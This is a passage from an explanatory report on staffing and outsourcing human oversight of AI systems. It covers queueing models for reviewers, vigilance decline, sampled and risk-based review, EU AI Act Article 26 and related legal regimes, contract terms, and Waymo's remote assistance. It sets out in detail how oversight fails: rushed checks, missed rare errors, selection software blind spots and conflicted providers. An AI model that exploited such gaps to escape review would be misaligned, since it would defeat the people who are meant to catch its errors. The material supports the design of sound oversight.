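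Handling times can also be more uneven than Erlang C assumes. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a reviewer who checks AI drafts and later has to repair any errors that got through. In its example, a task takes an hour by hand but 51 minutes on average with AI, counting repairs. Most AI-assisted tasks take half an hour, and a few take much longer. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the paper's formula gives a wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI, because the long repairs hold up the tasks behind them. When more than about three tasks arrive every four hours, the wait is shorter with AI, because the manual worker is close to overload.

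People who give up waiting complicate the calculation further. If they never return, Erlang C will overestimate the staff needed, although their problems may remain unsolved. If they try again later, they add to the load. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) examines telephone lines for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. A standard model, which assumed that callers who hang up never return, gave staffing levels up to 84% lower than a model that accounted for the effects of congestion. An oversight team could also underestimate the staff it needs if it counted only completed reports and ignored failed calls, such as those of a clerk who rang twice about a fault before getting through.

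Where these problems are large, a simulation is safer than a formula. *QUEST* (2021) describes a simulation of content moderation that can test, for example, whether reviewers in Texas have enough capacity to take over a queue from colleagues in India and the Philippines.

### Cutting the minutes per case

Assuming faster reviews is the easiest way to make a staffing plan look affordable. At three minutes a case instead of four, six people could keep the chance that a case has to wait just under 10%. But if the faster reviews let through three more errors an hour and each takes 20 minutes to fix, the repairs use up the whole hour of work saved, and the errors also harm patients or customers.

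Working faster can make people much less accurate. In a small pilot experiment, five radiologists made major misses in 16 of 60 cases when reading abdominal and pelvic CT scans faster than usual, compared with 6 of 60 at normal speed. The radiologists were not overseeing AI, and the sample was too small to give a reliable error rate for a given speed. Still, the result is a good reason to measure misses before and after changing a time target.

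Overseers may also cut their checks without any instruction to do so. Bartolucci and Vivo work out what a rational reviewer would do when time is short. The reviewer checks a draft only if the probability of an error exceeds

$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

where *θ* is the cost of delaying other work, *κ* is how quickly checking removes errors and *K* is the loss if an error escapes. A longer queue raises *θ*, so the reviewer lets riskier drafts through and spends less time on the rest. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer then ignores a draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, which they would have checked when work was quieter and safer.

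This comes from a model rather than observations of real reviewers, but interviews are consistent with it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people using AI agents said they adjusted their checks to the stakes and the time available. Under pressure, they prioritised finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced its output. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly rather than engaging with them critically. A later section describes reviewers who spent only seconds on each case.

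More time does not guarantee a better check either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of tests that could have exposed them. An employer should therefore set the minutes per case by timing people as they do the specific checks the task requires.

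### Idle time and long watches

In the pool of eight, each overseer spends half their time on cases. The other half allows the team to answer quickly, though a manager may see it as waste. Overseers can use this time for work they can drop at once, such as re-examining old decisions. They should not have a second task with its own deadline, since people in the chemical-plant experiment described earlier had other tasks and skipped checks.

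Erlang C covers cases that trigger an alert. Watching a screen for faults that trigger none is a different job, and people get worse at it over time. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, trace this research to Norman Mackworth, whom the British commissioned in 1943 to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes, while *Underload on the Road*, a paper on partly automated driving, puts most of the decline in the first 15 minutes.

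Researchers disagree about whether this decline happens outside the laboratory. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one researcher who argues that it comes from forcing people to do an artificial task, and a mammography study in which readers' sensitivity did not fall over time. But they also cite realistic studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring that did find a decline. The mammography readers may have done better because they care about missing a cancer, unlike a double jump in a laboratory task.

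Both too much and too little work can harm vigilance. In one experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues describe, performance declined under low and high mental load but held steady under moderate load. Later studies have not always reproduced this result. Giving a bored overseer another task may therefore help, as long as it doesn't overload them. Rest breaks and control over the pace of the work have also helped in some studies.

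Rare faults are harder to catch, even for a fresh overseer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. In one study, where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them. Combining more people's judgements, which usually reduces errors, did not reduce these misses because most people made the same mistake. Faults could be even harder to catch in an AI system that is wrong only once in a hundred cases.

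*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes splitting long watches into shifts and rotating people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. It does not settle how long a turn should last, but half an hour is a reasonable starting point given the laboratory results. An overseer who alternates 30 minutes of watching with 30 minutes of other work covers a screen only half the time, so each screen needs two people. A central team can arrange this easily. A site with one overseer can't, so it should have an automatic alert instead.

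### Reviewing only some of the cases

Reducing the number of cases lowers the workload without making overseers review each case faster. If better instructions to an AI agent cut the cases from 60 an hour to 30, a case would have the same 6% chance of waiting with five overseers as it had before with eight. Besanson suggests this kind of change when a queue is overloaded and argues that it can help more than hiring.

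The other way is to leave some outputs unreviewed. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions an hour, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewing them all at four minutes each is a load of about 67, while reviewing 60 is the familiar load of four. How the organisation picks those 60 makes a great difference:

- A random sample of 60 will contain about one of the 20 errors. It gives a fair estimate of the error rate over time but prevents almost no harm.
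- If software picks the 60 riskiest decisions and these include 12 of the errors, reviewers who catch 80% will stop nine or ten. Eight errors an hour still pass with nobody looking.

Risk-based selection also tends to help people catch a larger share of errors, because they miss fewer when errors are common. One in five of the selected decisions is wrong, compared with one in 50 overall. But risky cases are often more difficult. If they take six minutes each, the load rises from four to six, and the pool again needs 11 people.

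The main danger is that the selection software may miss a whole type of error, which reviewers will then never see. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated two ways to check food-benefit cases. In one, people reviewed only the cases that AI flagged. In the other, they also reviewed unflagged cases in the ordinary way. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, flagged-only review brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, compared with 25 for the combined approach. Even when the AI flagged all of those errors, the figures were 21 and 27.

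Under the combined approach, flagged cases received no ordinary review afterwards, so an error that the reviewer failed to correct could not be caught later. Random checks should therefore include some cases that a person has already reviewed.

In the example of 1,000 decisions, the team could use ten of its 60 hourly reviews to check a random sample of the decisions that the software did not select. Over a 40-hour week it would review 400 of them, which should contain about four errors. If it found 12, the selection software would probably be missing something new. If it found none, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or about seven wrong decisions an hour.

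Sampling suits decisions that the organisation can reverse, such as wrongly delaying a refund. It is a poor safeguard where a single error can do lasting harm, and the AI Act rules it out for face matches that the Act requires two people to confirm. If an organisation can't review every such decision, it should let the system make fewer of them.

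## Deciding what may be outsourced and on what terms

Keeping eight overseers on duty day and night takes about 42 employees, which is more than many deployers can hire for one task. A supplier can use the same night shift for several clients. A deployer considering outsourcing has to find out whether the law lets outsiders do the work and which tasks they could do well. It then needs a contract that gives it some control over people it does not manage.

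### Whether Article 26 allows outside overseers

The AI Act does not expressly allow or forbid outside overseers. Article 26, in the text on the European Commission's website, requires a deployer to assign oversight to "natural persons" with the four qualities described earlier, and leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. The Commission has not expressly said in its published guidance whether those persons may be outsiders. Its planned guidelines on Article 26 may address the question, but they will not be binding.

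The wording is a fairly good argument for allowing outsiders to oversee a system. A natural person is a human being as opposed to a company, so a contractor's employee qualifies as much as the deployer's own staff do. The Act's AI literacy rule also covers both staff and "other persons" who operate or use AI systems on the deployer's behalf. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this phrase survived the July 2026 changes. In answers that AESIA reproduces, the Commission gives a contractor, a service provider and a client as examples of such people. If a contractor can operate a system for the deployer, it would be odd if the contractor could not also oversee it.

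The closest official statement concerns a different part of the Act, the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that a company remains the deployer even if contractors or freelancers help to operate the system on its behalf and under its responsibility and control. The Act uses one definition of "deployer" throughout, so the same should hold under Article 26. But the statement is about operating a system rather than overseeing it, and the guidelines behind it are not binding.

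Article 26 could be read more narrowly because it refers to the deployer's "own resources", which could mean its own staff. But that phrase comes from a clause that protects the deployer's freedom, and people whose time a company has bought are arguably among its resources. A lawyer could also argue that when EU lawmakers want to let outsiders into a role they say so, as they did for data protection officers. But they are also explicit when they want someone in-house. The rules on medical devices, described below, require a person "within their organisation" and make an exception for small firms. Article 26 contains no such requirement, so it doesn't need an exception to allow outsiders.

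The third argument, that an outsider cannot have real authority inside someone else's company, is the most serious in practice. It limits how a deployer may outsource oversight but does not rule out outsourcing. An agency reviewer who can reject an output without asking anyone has more authority than an employee who needs a manager's consent.

The better reading is therefore that outsiders may act as overseers if each of them has the four qualities in Article 26, but only the Court of Justice can settle the point. Until it does, a cautious deployer will keep at least one qualified overseer on its own staff, whom it needs for other reasons too. It should also have the supplier name either the people who will do the work or the posts and the qualifications each requires. A contract that promises only "a review service" assigns oversight to a company, not to a natural person.

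### Handing over the work but not the responsibility

A deployer that outsources oversight work keeps its legal duties. If a hospital chooses an AI bleed detector and hires an outside company's radiologists to check its output, the hospital is still the deployer. It must suspend the tool if the tool may present a risk, and it must report serious incidents.

The position changes if the hospital buys finished readings and lets the teleradiology company decide whether and how to use AI. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a firm that commissions an advertisement but has no say over how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, the teleradiology company would be the deployer, and the hospital would have bought a medical service. Renaming the contract is not enough to get this result,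 because the Commission takes using a system under one's authority to mean taking responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how people use it, even without technical control.

Data protection law leads to a similar result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a control and argues that the organisation remains accountable under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) even when a human reviewer has approved an AI agent's action. When the reviewer handles 300 proposals a day, the paper regards such approvals as evidence that the oversight design has failed. It also notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's owner and its reviewer, so a deployer should not expect a reviewer's approval to protect it.

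A contract can shift some of the financial risk to the supplier by requiring it to compensate the deployer for errors its reviewers miss, which gives it a reason to be careful. But the regulator will still hold the deployer responsible, and a small supplier may be unable to pay for a large mistake.

Outsourcing also gives the deployer less control over the causes of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) attributes this bias partly to the system's design, which the provider controls, and partly to motivation and working conditions, which the deployer controls. After outsourcing, the supplier of the overseers sets their shifts, targets and pay, but the Act gives no specific duties to a company that only supplies overseers. The Act also does not require a written contract between the deployer and this supplier, so the deployer has to write its own rules for the supplier. According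 to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the Act requires a written contract only between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts.

Before first using a high-risk AI system, some deployers must also assess its effect on fundamental rights and describe how they will carry out human oversight. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to assess and price life and health insurance. They normally notify the authorities of the results. A lender that later outsources this oversight should therefore update the description in its assessment.

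### Three older regimes that allow outsiders

EU law has for years allowed outsiders to do comparable work under certain conditions. These regimes are only analogies for most deployers, but part of one applies directly to banks, because Article 26 treats a financial institution as having met its duty to monitor an AI system if it follows the governance rules of financial law. This provision does not cover the separate duty to assign competent overseers.

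#### Data protection officers

A data protection officer advises an organisation on privacy law and monitors whether it complies. The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) allows the officer to be an employee or to work under a service contract, whatever the organisation's size. One officer may serve a whole group of companies if every establishment can easily reach the officer. Public authorities may also share an officer, taking account of their size and structure.

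Article 38 protects the officer's position. The organisation must involve the officer early and give them resources and access to its data and operations. It may not tell them how to do the job or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to top management, and any other duties must not create a conflict of interest.

WP29, the group of EU privacy regulators, issued guidelines on data protection officers in 2017 that also cover outside teams. Every team member must meet the conditions for the role, and the protection against unfair termination covers both the supplier's contract and each member's job. WP29 recommends naming one person in charge of each client and reserving a set share of working time for the role so that other duties do not displace it.

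The EDPS's *Position paper on the role of Data Protection Officers* (2018) is much more restrictive about outsourcing. The EDPS wanted the EU's own institutions to keep it to a strict minimum, because an employee knows how the institution works and can better keep its secrets. It would allow shared officers only in exceptional cases, with some physical presence at each institution. It also pointed out that a shared officer has a conflict of interest when one client wants to send data to the other. An outside overseer who serves two competing lenders could face a similar problem.

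Organisations have not always met the conditions set in law. The consultancy Forvis Mazars lists failings that the EU's data protection board reported in January 2024, including too few resources, conflicts of interest and data protection officers who did not report to top management. These problems affect the role in general, so employing the officer directly would not necessarily avoid them.

Management may also reject the officer's advice, although WP29 recommends recording the reasons. AI overseers often need the power to stop a system, which the officer lacks. The GDPR is therefore a good precedent for outsourcing audits and monitoring, but a poor one for outsourcing that power.

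#### The compliance person at a device maker

Article 15 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person ensures that each device is properly checked before release, the technical documents are up to date, and the manufacturer monitors devices after sale and reports problems. They need a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science, and a year's professional experience in device regulation or quality management. Four years of such experience can replace the degree.

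Only manufacturers with fewer than 50 staff, and annual turnover or a balance sheet total of no more than €10 million, may use an outsider for this. The outsider must be "permanently and continuously at their disposal". The manufacturer may not disadvantage the person for doing the job properly, whether or not they are an employee.

Here the lawmakers treated outsourcing as a concession to firms too small to hire a specialist. The rules may differ because this person's work can delay a product, whereas a data protection officer only advises.

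#### Banks

Banks of any size may outsource, but the European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines warn them against becoming "empty shells". A bank must keep enough staff and structure to make its own decisions and supervise its suppliers, and its management body stays fully responsible. For a critical or important function, the bank must be able, within a reasonable time, to move the work to another supplier, take it back or stop the activity. In July 2025 the Authority proposed replacing these guidelines with broader ones on third-party risk, so a bank should check which version covers its contract.

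The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs banks' contracts for digital services. A bank may have an outside company verify its compliance with the rules on technology risk, but the bank remains fully responsible for that verification. DORA also requires exit plans for services that support critical or important functions. A supplier's hosted monitoring dashboard would probably fall under DORA, while an agency whose reviewers log in to the bank's own system may fall under the outsourcing guidelines instead.

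The banking idea also appears in discussions of AI. Futurium's *Outsourcing Arrangements* argues that an organisation that outsources AI work must still be able to operate independently. The post is on a Commission-run forum and has no official standing.

| | Data protection officer | Compliance person at a device maker | Bank function |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may use an outsider** | Any organisation | Small manufacturers only | Any bank that keeps enough substance |
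| **Availability** | Easy to reach from every establishment, if shared by a group | Permanently and continuously at the firm's disposal | Precise service targets for critical or important functions |
| **Independence** | No instructions, penalties or conflicts; reports to top management | No disadvantage for doing the job properly | The bank identifies and manages conflicts |
| **What stays inside** | Responsibility for compliance; the decision whether to follow advice | The manufacturer's own legal duties | Full responsibility; the ability to supervise, move or end the service |

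### A test for outsourcing an oversight task

These regimes and Article 26 together suggest six conditions. A deployer should check them separately for each task, since a supplier that analyses monthly figures well may be unable to answer the telephone at night.

| Condition | What the deployer should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Competence | Every person on the supplier's roster knows the work and this system's typical errors |
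| Authority | The overseer can reject an output or stop the system, as the task requires, without waiting for a manager |
| Information | The overseer sees the records, logs and system version in time to use them |
| Availability | Someone can reach a case before it does harm, including at night and when other clients need help |
| Independence | Neither the overseer nor the supplier loses by reporting a fault |
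| Knowledge kept in-house | At least one employee can judge the supplier's work and organise a replacement |

A supplier has to meet all six requirements, because strength in one does not make up for failure in another. An expert who cannot see the patient's earlier scans may miss an obvious error, and one who sees everything but has to email a request to stop the system may be too late.

It is easy to underestimate how much information an outside reviewer needs. Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring gets worse when signs of trouble are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. A deployer may cause this problem by restricting the reviewer's access, even for good privacy reasons. To test whether the access is sufficient, the deployer should give one of the supplier's reviewers ten old cases with known errors and only the access the contract allows. If an employee with full access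 finds nine errors and the reviewer finds five, the two can look for the missing information before the service starts.

The condition specific to outsourcing is that the deployer keeps enough knowledge in-house to judge the supplier's reviews. It can lose that knowledge without noticing. In the first year, the employees who used to do the reviews can tell whether the supplier does them well. After three years they may have left, and the deployer may know only what the supplier reports. It can slow this loss by having its own staff re-check a small share of cases. If a bank's supplier reviews 1,000 loan decisions a week at six minutes each, re-checking 5% takes a bank employee five hours a week.

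### Which tasks to hand over and which to keep

| Task | May an outsider do it? | What the deployer should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Output review | Yes, if the records are enough and the reviewer can respond in time | Cases that need local knowledge; the definition of an error; re-checks of a sample |
| Drift monitoring | Yes, especially for a small deployer | Data on outcomes; alarm thresholds; someone who understands the results |
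| Stop decision | An emergency stop, yes | The legal duty to suspend; its own stop button; the decision to restart |
| Audit | Yes, and often preferably | The scope of the audit; the duty to act on its findings |

A supplier's reviewer can compare a proposed loan rejection with the applicant's bank statements and see that the AI system has misread an income, but may not know that the factory where the applicant works has just reopened after a fire. The bank could let the supplier handle routine cases and send any that depend on local circumstances to the branch. The bank should also define what counts as an error, because otherwise the supplier would set the standard for judging its own work.

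**Drift monitoring.** A small hospital has good reason to outsource this task. The one in the earlier example sees about 45 bleeds a year, too few to notice quickly that its tool has begun to miss more of them. A supplier that combines data from 20 such hospitals would see about 225 bleeds every three months. If the tool's detection rate fell from 90% to 80% at all of them, missed bleeds would rise from about 22 to 45 per quarter, which would be hard to overlook.

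The combined figures can also hide a local fault. If a new scanner, for instance, made the tool less accurate at only one of the 20 hospitals, the total would rise by about one missed bleed in three months. The hospital should therefore keep its own weekly counts of alerts and overrides. It also has to send the supplier the final diagnoses, because nobody can tell which bleeds the tool missed without them.

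During a night shift, the supplier's employee may be the first to see a danger, so the deployer can give that person standing written authority to stop the system under stated conditions. The deployer also needs its own stop button, because Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for suspending the system, and the supplier may not answer or may disagree. The deployer should also decide whether to restart the system, because it answers to patients or customers.

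**Audit.** The main reason to outsource an audit is independence. The city described earlier hired an outside auditor because its own audit office used the recruitment tool. But an auditor that earns most of its income from one client may be less independent than an employee whose position is protected. The deployer can limit this problem by having the auditor report to the board, fixing the fee in advance and changing auditors every few years. A later section covers the outside evaluators that AI developers use.

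The same supplier should not do all four tasks: reviewing the outputs, reporting the error rate, deciding when the rate is too high and auditing the result. If it does, a single weakness in its method could affect every check. A deployer that wants only one supplier should at least keep the audit separate.

### Terms the contract should contain

Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system proposes 1,000 rejections each week, and the bank hires a company to check them before applicants are told. Most of the headings below appear in the banking rules, but the figures are invented.

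| Subject | What the contract could require |
|---|---|
| Response times | A decision on 95% of cases within one working day of the system's output; the bank's own staff take any case older than two days; the supplier's duty manager answers urgent calls within ten minutes |
| Audit rights | The bank and its regulators may inspect premises, logs and training records, and may insert test cases without warning |
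| Subcontracting | None without written consent; the same terms bind any subcontractor; the bank has a current list of reviewers |
| Data protection | Reviewers use the files only for this work, on the bank's instructions; the supplier reports breaches at once and deletes or returns the data at the end |
| Pay | A fee for agreed hours, with a small part depending on quality |
| Incidents | The supplier reports a suspected fault in the system within an hour, preserves the evidence and helps to investigate |
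| Exit | Three months of continued service after notice; a usable copy of all decisions and reasons; help in training the next team |

The contract should specify when the response time starts. If it starts when a reviewer opens the case, the supplier can meet every target while cases wait in a queue for days. An average response time is not enough either, as the staffing calculations showed, so the contract should also state what happens to late cases. For rejected loans, the bank's staff can take over. For a system that acts in seconds, it may be safest to block the action until a person has looked at it.

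#### Capacity when every client calls at once

A supplier keeps its price down by sharing staff among clients, which creates a risk that no client can see on its own. Suppose it has 12 reviewers on duty for six hospitals that use the same CT tool. Each hospital may believe it can call on all 12, but if a faulty update causes problems at all six hospitals at the same time, each gets the equivalent of two reviewers.

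A deployer should therefore ask which other clients use the same system and how many reviewers the supplier guarantees it if the system fails for several clients at once. It is cheaper to let the supplier stop the system when the review queue passes a set length than to reserve staff, but the deployer then needs a fallback ready. A promise of "priority support" means little if all six hospitals have bought it, so the deployer and supplier should rehearse a shared failure under either arrangement.

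#### Pay that does not reward speed alone

If the bank pays a price per case, it pays only for work done, but the supplier earns more when reviewers rush. Suppose the bank pays €4 per review and each reviewer costs the supplier €24 an hour. A reviewer who takes six minutes per case completes ten an hour, which leaves the supplier €16. At two minutes per case, the reviewer completes 30 and the supplier keeps €96. Any errors missed by rushing cost the supplier nothing unless someone finds them.

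Paying by the hour removes that incentive but rewards slowness. The bank could agree on a normal range, such as eight to 12 cases an hour, and ask for an explanation when a reviewer falls outside it. Up to a tenth of the fee could depend on how reviewers handle test cases with known answers. The score should count both the wrong rejections they let through and the correct ones they overturn. If it counted only the wrong rejections let through, a reviewer could earn full marks by overturning every rejection.

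The contract should also apply these rules to the reviewers, because a supplier paid by the hour can still pay its staff by the case. The next section describes how outsourcing has worked in content review and for robotaxis.

#### Data, instructions and training

A supplier that checks loan files on the bank's behalf usually counts as a processor under the GDPR, meaning a company that handles personal data for someone else. Article 28 requires a contract that obliges the supplier to follow the bank's documented instructions, keep the data secure and obtain the bank's authorisation before passing the data to another processor. If the supplier used the files to train its own product, it would be using the data for its own purpose and would need its own legal basis.

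Reviewers can follow the bank's instructions about data and still reach their own decisions. The bank may tell them which documents to open and what its lending rules are, but it should not tell them how many rejections to confirm. The contract can protect this independence by forbidding quotas for approvals or overrides, and by preventing the bank from terminating the supplier for reporting faults in good faith. The termination clause borrows the protection that WP29 describes for outside data protection officers.

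The bank must also take measures to support the AI literacy of the people who work on its behalf. It is less clear whether the bank's contract must require a service provider to prove this. The law firm Travers Smith calls the Commission's answer equivocal in *The EU AI Act's AI literacy requirement*. Including this requirement is safer. General AI literacy is not enough for Article 26, so the bank should also ask how each reviewer performed on examples of this system's known errors.

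#### Reporting incidents and ending the contract

The deployer must report a serious incident immediately after identifying it. The Act does not specify whether a deployer has identified an incident when only its supplier knows about it. A bank that learns on Monday what its supplier saw on Friday will find it hard to show that it acted promptly. The contract should therefore set a deadline, in hours, for the supplier to notify the deployer, and require it to report suspected incidents without waiting to confirm them.

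A deployer cannot be sure that its exit plan works until it has tried it. Once a year, its own staff could take back one day's cases, using the instructions and records that a new team would inherit. In the bank's example, that would be about 200 cases, or 20 hours of work. If five loan officers cannot clear them in half a day each, or cannot follow the supplier's notes, the bank depends on the supplier more than it thought. The plan should also cover a sudden bankruptcy, when the supplier cannot be held to three months' notice. For some systems, the quickest exit is to stop using the AI and make decisions manually for a while.

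### When the provider oversees its own system

Some deployers may want to buy oversight from the company that sold them the system. The provider knows how the model works, can compare its performance across many customers and can repair faults without waiting for anyone else. It must already monitor high-risk systems after sale. For a small clinic, the provider may be the only company able to do the work at a reasonable price.

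But the provider has reasons not to find fault with its own product. If customers pay per scan, the provider loses income when they stop using the tool. If a fault is confirmed, the provider may have to correct or recall the system at every customer and tell the authorities. Its staff may also share the assumptions that produced the error. Engineers who believed that calcifications would never confuse the tool are unlikely to look for them as a cause.

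The provider's role in writing the oversight instructions creates another conflict of interest. A provider that also sells reviewers by the hour gains by requiring more review than the risk justifies, while one that includes oversight in a fixed price gains by requiring less. The deployer should ask for the reasoning and test results behind the level of review the provider requires, and get a second opinion before buying oversight from that provider.

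The AI Act does not expressly forbid provider-run oversight, but it makes the provider responsible for designing the system and the deployer responsible for organising oversight, so that each can notice the other's failures. If the provider does both, the deployer has to replace that check. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a data protection officer may have a conflict of interest if another role lets them decide the purposes and methods of the data processing they monitor. The ruling does not cover AI overseers, but a provider that oversees a system it designed is in a similar position.

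Banning outsourced oversight would lose useful expertise. The deployer can let the provider raise an alarm or stop the system, but not dismiss an alarm as false on its own. The deployer can also pay the provider the same fee whether or not the system is running. Logs should go straight to the deployer so that the provider cannot choose which figures to show. The provider should not control the audit or decide whether to restart the system.

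The deployer should also re-check cases that the provider has passed as correct. Suppose the provider's reviewers report that 1% of the outputs they pass are wrong, and a hospital's own radiologist examines 100 of them chosen at random. The chance of finding four or more errors is about 2% if the provider is right and about 74% if the true rate is 5%. Four errors would therefore justify a larger check before anyone accuses the provider of hiding something, since its reviewers may have defined an error differently.

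The same conflict can arise without any outsourcing. At Mayo Clinic, which both builds and uses its radiology algorithms, colleagues of the developers may have to decide whether an algorithm is good enough to keep. A hospital in that position needs the same separation between the people who built the system and the people who can decide to restart it, but may find this harder to enforce because it has no contract.

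## Outsourced and remote oversight in practice

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines who help its driverless cars when the software can't reliably decide what to do. An assistant in Michigan made the best-documented mistake, although critics have concentrated on the assistants abroad. Remote work and outsourcing are separate issues, and a deployer that confuses them may fix the wrong one. Social media companies have outsourced oversight on a much larger scale, paying contract workers to review posts that software has flagged.

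### What a remote assistant controls

Remote assistance means that a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a vehicle that is driving itself. In remote driving, by contrast, the person steers and brakes. Waymo says its assistants, whom it calls agents, only advise. Its letter in Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Company Responses to RAO Letter* (2026) describes how a request works ("RAO" stands for remote assistance operator):

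1. The driving software meets an ambiguous scene, such as a blocked lane, and sends a request. It may do so even when it could safely go on.
2. The request goes to a free agent who has passed the test for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at the scene, then answers a question or suggests a path.
4. The software uses or rejects the advice. It keeps control of the car throughout, and usually settles the question before an answer arrives.
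5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, which may come from any car.

The exchange usually takes seconds. Agents do not watch any car continuously, so they cannot catch a mistake unless the software first flags uncertainty. Of the four oversight steps described earlier, the software does the monitoring and calls a person only for the steps that follow it.

Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean. A senior team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing. Its members can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, though by February 2026 they had done this only in training. Tesla gives its operators more control, allowing them to drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

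In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked but hit a child, who had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, then called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. Because agents take seconds to answer requests, the agent could not have prevented the collision, but could get help.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 agents were on duty in February for 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43. As the staffing calculations showed, this ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the number and length of requests. Waymo's cars were giving 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour. If each ride produced one request that took an agent 30 seconds, about 20 agents would be busy at any time. Four such requests per ride would require about 80 agents, more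 than the 70 on duty.

### Who employs the agents

SFist (2026) reports that the agents in the Philippines became a political issue on 4 February 2026, when Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee about them. Two days later, CleanTechnica's *Waymo's Fully Autonomous Vehicles Have Fleet Response Agents in the Philippines* (2026) noted that Waymo had not disclosed whether the agents were employees or contractors. The outlet found no Waymo entity in the Philippine trade department's public records.

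Waymo's letter of 17 February comes closest to showing whether remote agents are outsourced. About half of Waymo's agents work in two Philippine cities, and Waymo oversees them "through vendor partners with direct Waymo supervision". Supervisors help the agents during their shifts and check their work together with Waymo's managers. Waymo does not name the vendors in the letter or state who employs the agents, but a company would have little need for a vendor to supervise its own staff, so the work is very probably outsourced as well as offshore.

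Some of Waymo's American agents may be contractors too. TaskUs, an outsourcing company that also operates in the Philippines, has advertised for a team lead to run a dispatch team for autonomous vehicles, under the title *Waymo Team Lead-3*. It has also advertised for people in Novi to guide vehicles in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin, under the title *Autonomous Vehicle Support Specialist*. The Novi advertisement does not name the client, and TaskUs posted a version of it in May 2026, so it cannot show who employed the agents there in January. By contrast, Tesla and Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, say that all their assistants are employees in the United States.

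### Senator Markey's inquiry

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven companies 14 questions about remote assistance. The table gives some of their answers, drawn from the companies' letters and the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The delay is the time a message takes to travel one way between vehicle and assistant.

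| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | US |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140; worst case 500 | US |
| Motional | United States | 300 from vehicle to assistant, 80 back | US, except a few assistants who cannot get one because of a disability |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | US |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | US, for at least three years |
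| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 for US centres, 250 for those abroad | Philippine licence for agents there |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 | US |

None of the seven companies disclosed how often assistants intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests reveals little about its software, because the software resolves most requests without help. That is a fair objection to counting all requests, but Waymo could report the answered ones separately. To judge whether assistants are overloaded, a regulator needs to know how many answers each gives in an hour and how often the car acts on them.

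Markey's office treats the longer delay from the Philippines as a safety risk. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The delays at Waymo's centres differ by a tenth of a second, during which a car at 25 mph travels a little over a metre. This difference would matter to someone steering the car, but much less to someone who takes several seconds to read and answer a question, particularly if the car has stopped.

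Unusually long delays are more worrying. Waymo's figures are medians (Markey's office calls them averages), so half of all messages take at least that long. Waymo did not give a worst-case figure, but it said that a car that loses its connection can find a safe place to pull over, and that if one centre fails, another takes over its work. Having centres on two continents probably makes it easier for one to cover for another.

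On licences, Markey's office objects that traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo replies that agents in the Philippines learn American local road rules, pass a test for each type of request and retrain every six months. Testing agents on actual requests should reveal more about their competence than a driving licence does, but only if the test includes difficult local cases. Waymo also told Markey that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme in 2025, including a multi-day visit to one site. The audit confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best practice for training and operations, but error rates would be needed to show how often agents answer correctly.

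Markey also fears that hostile actors could take over an overseas centre and that foreign law may protect data less strongly. Distance and jurisdiction matter here, whoever employs the agents. According to his office, he has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate and is working on legislation.

### Whether advice can amount to driving

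Waymo's main defence is that its agents cannot make a car do something unsafe. In one example from its letter, the software delayed taking an agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The other six companies gave Markey similar assurances.

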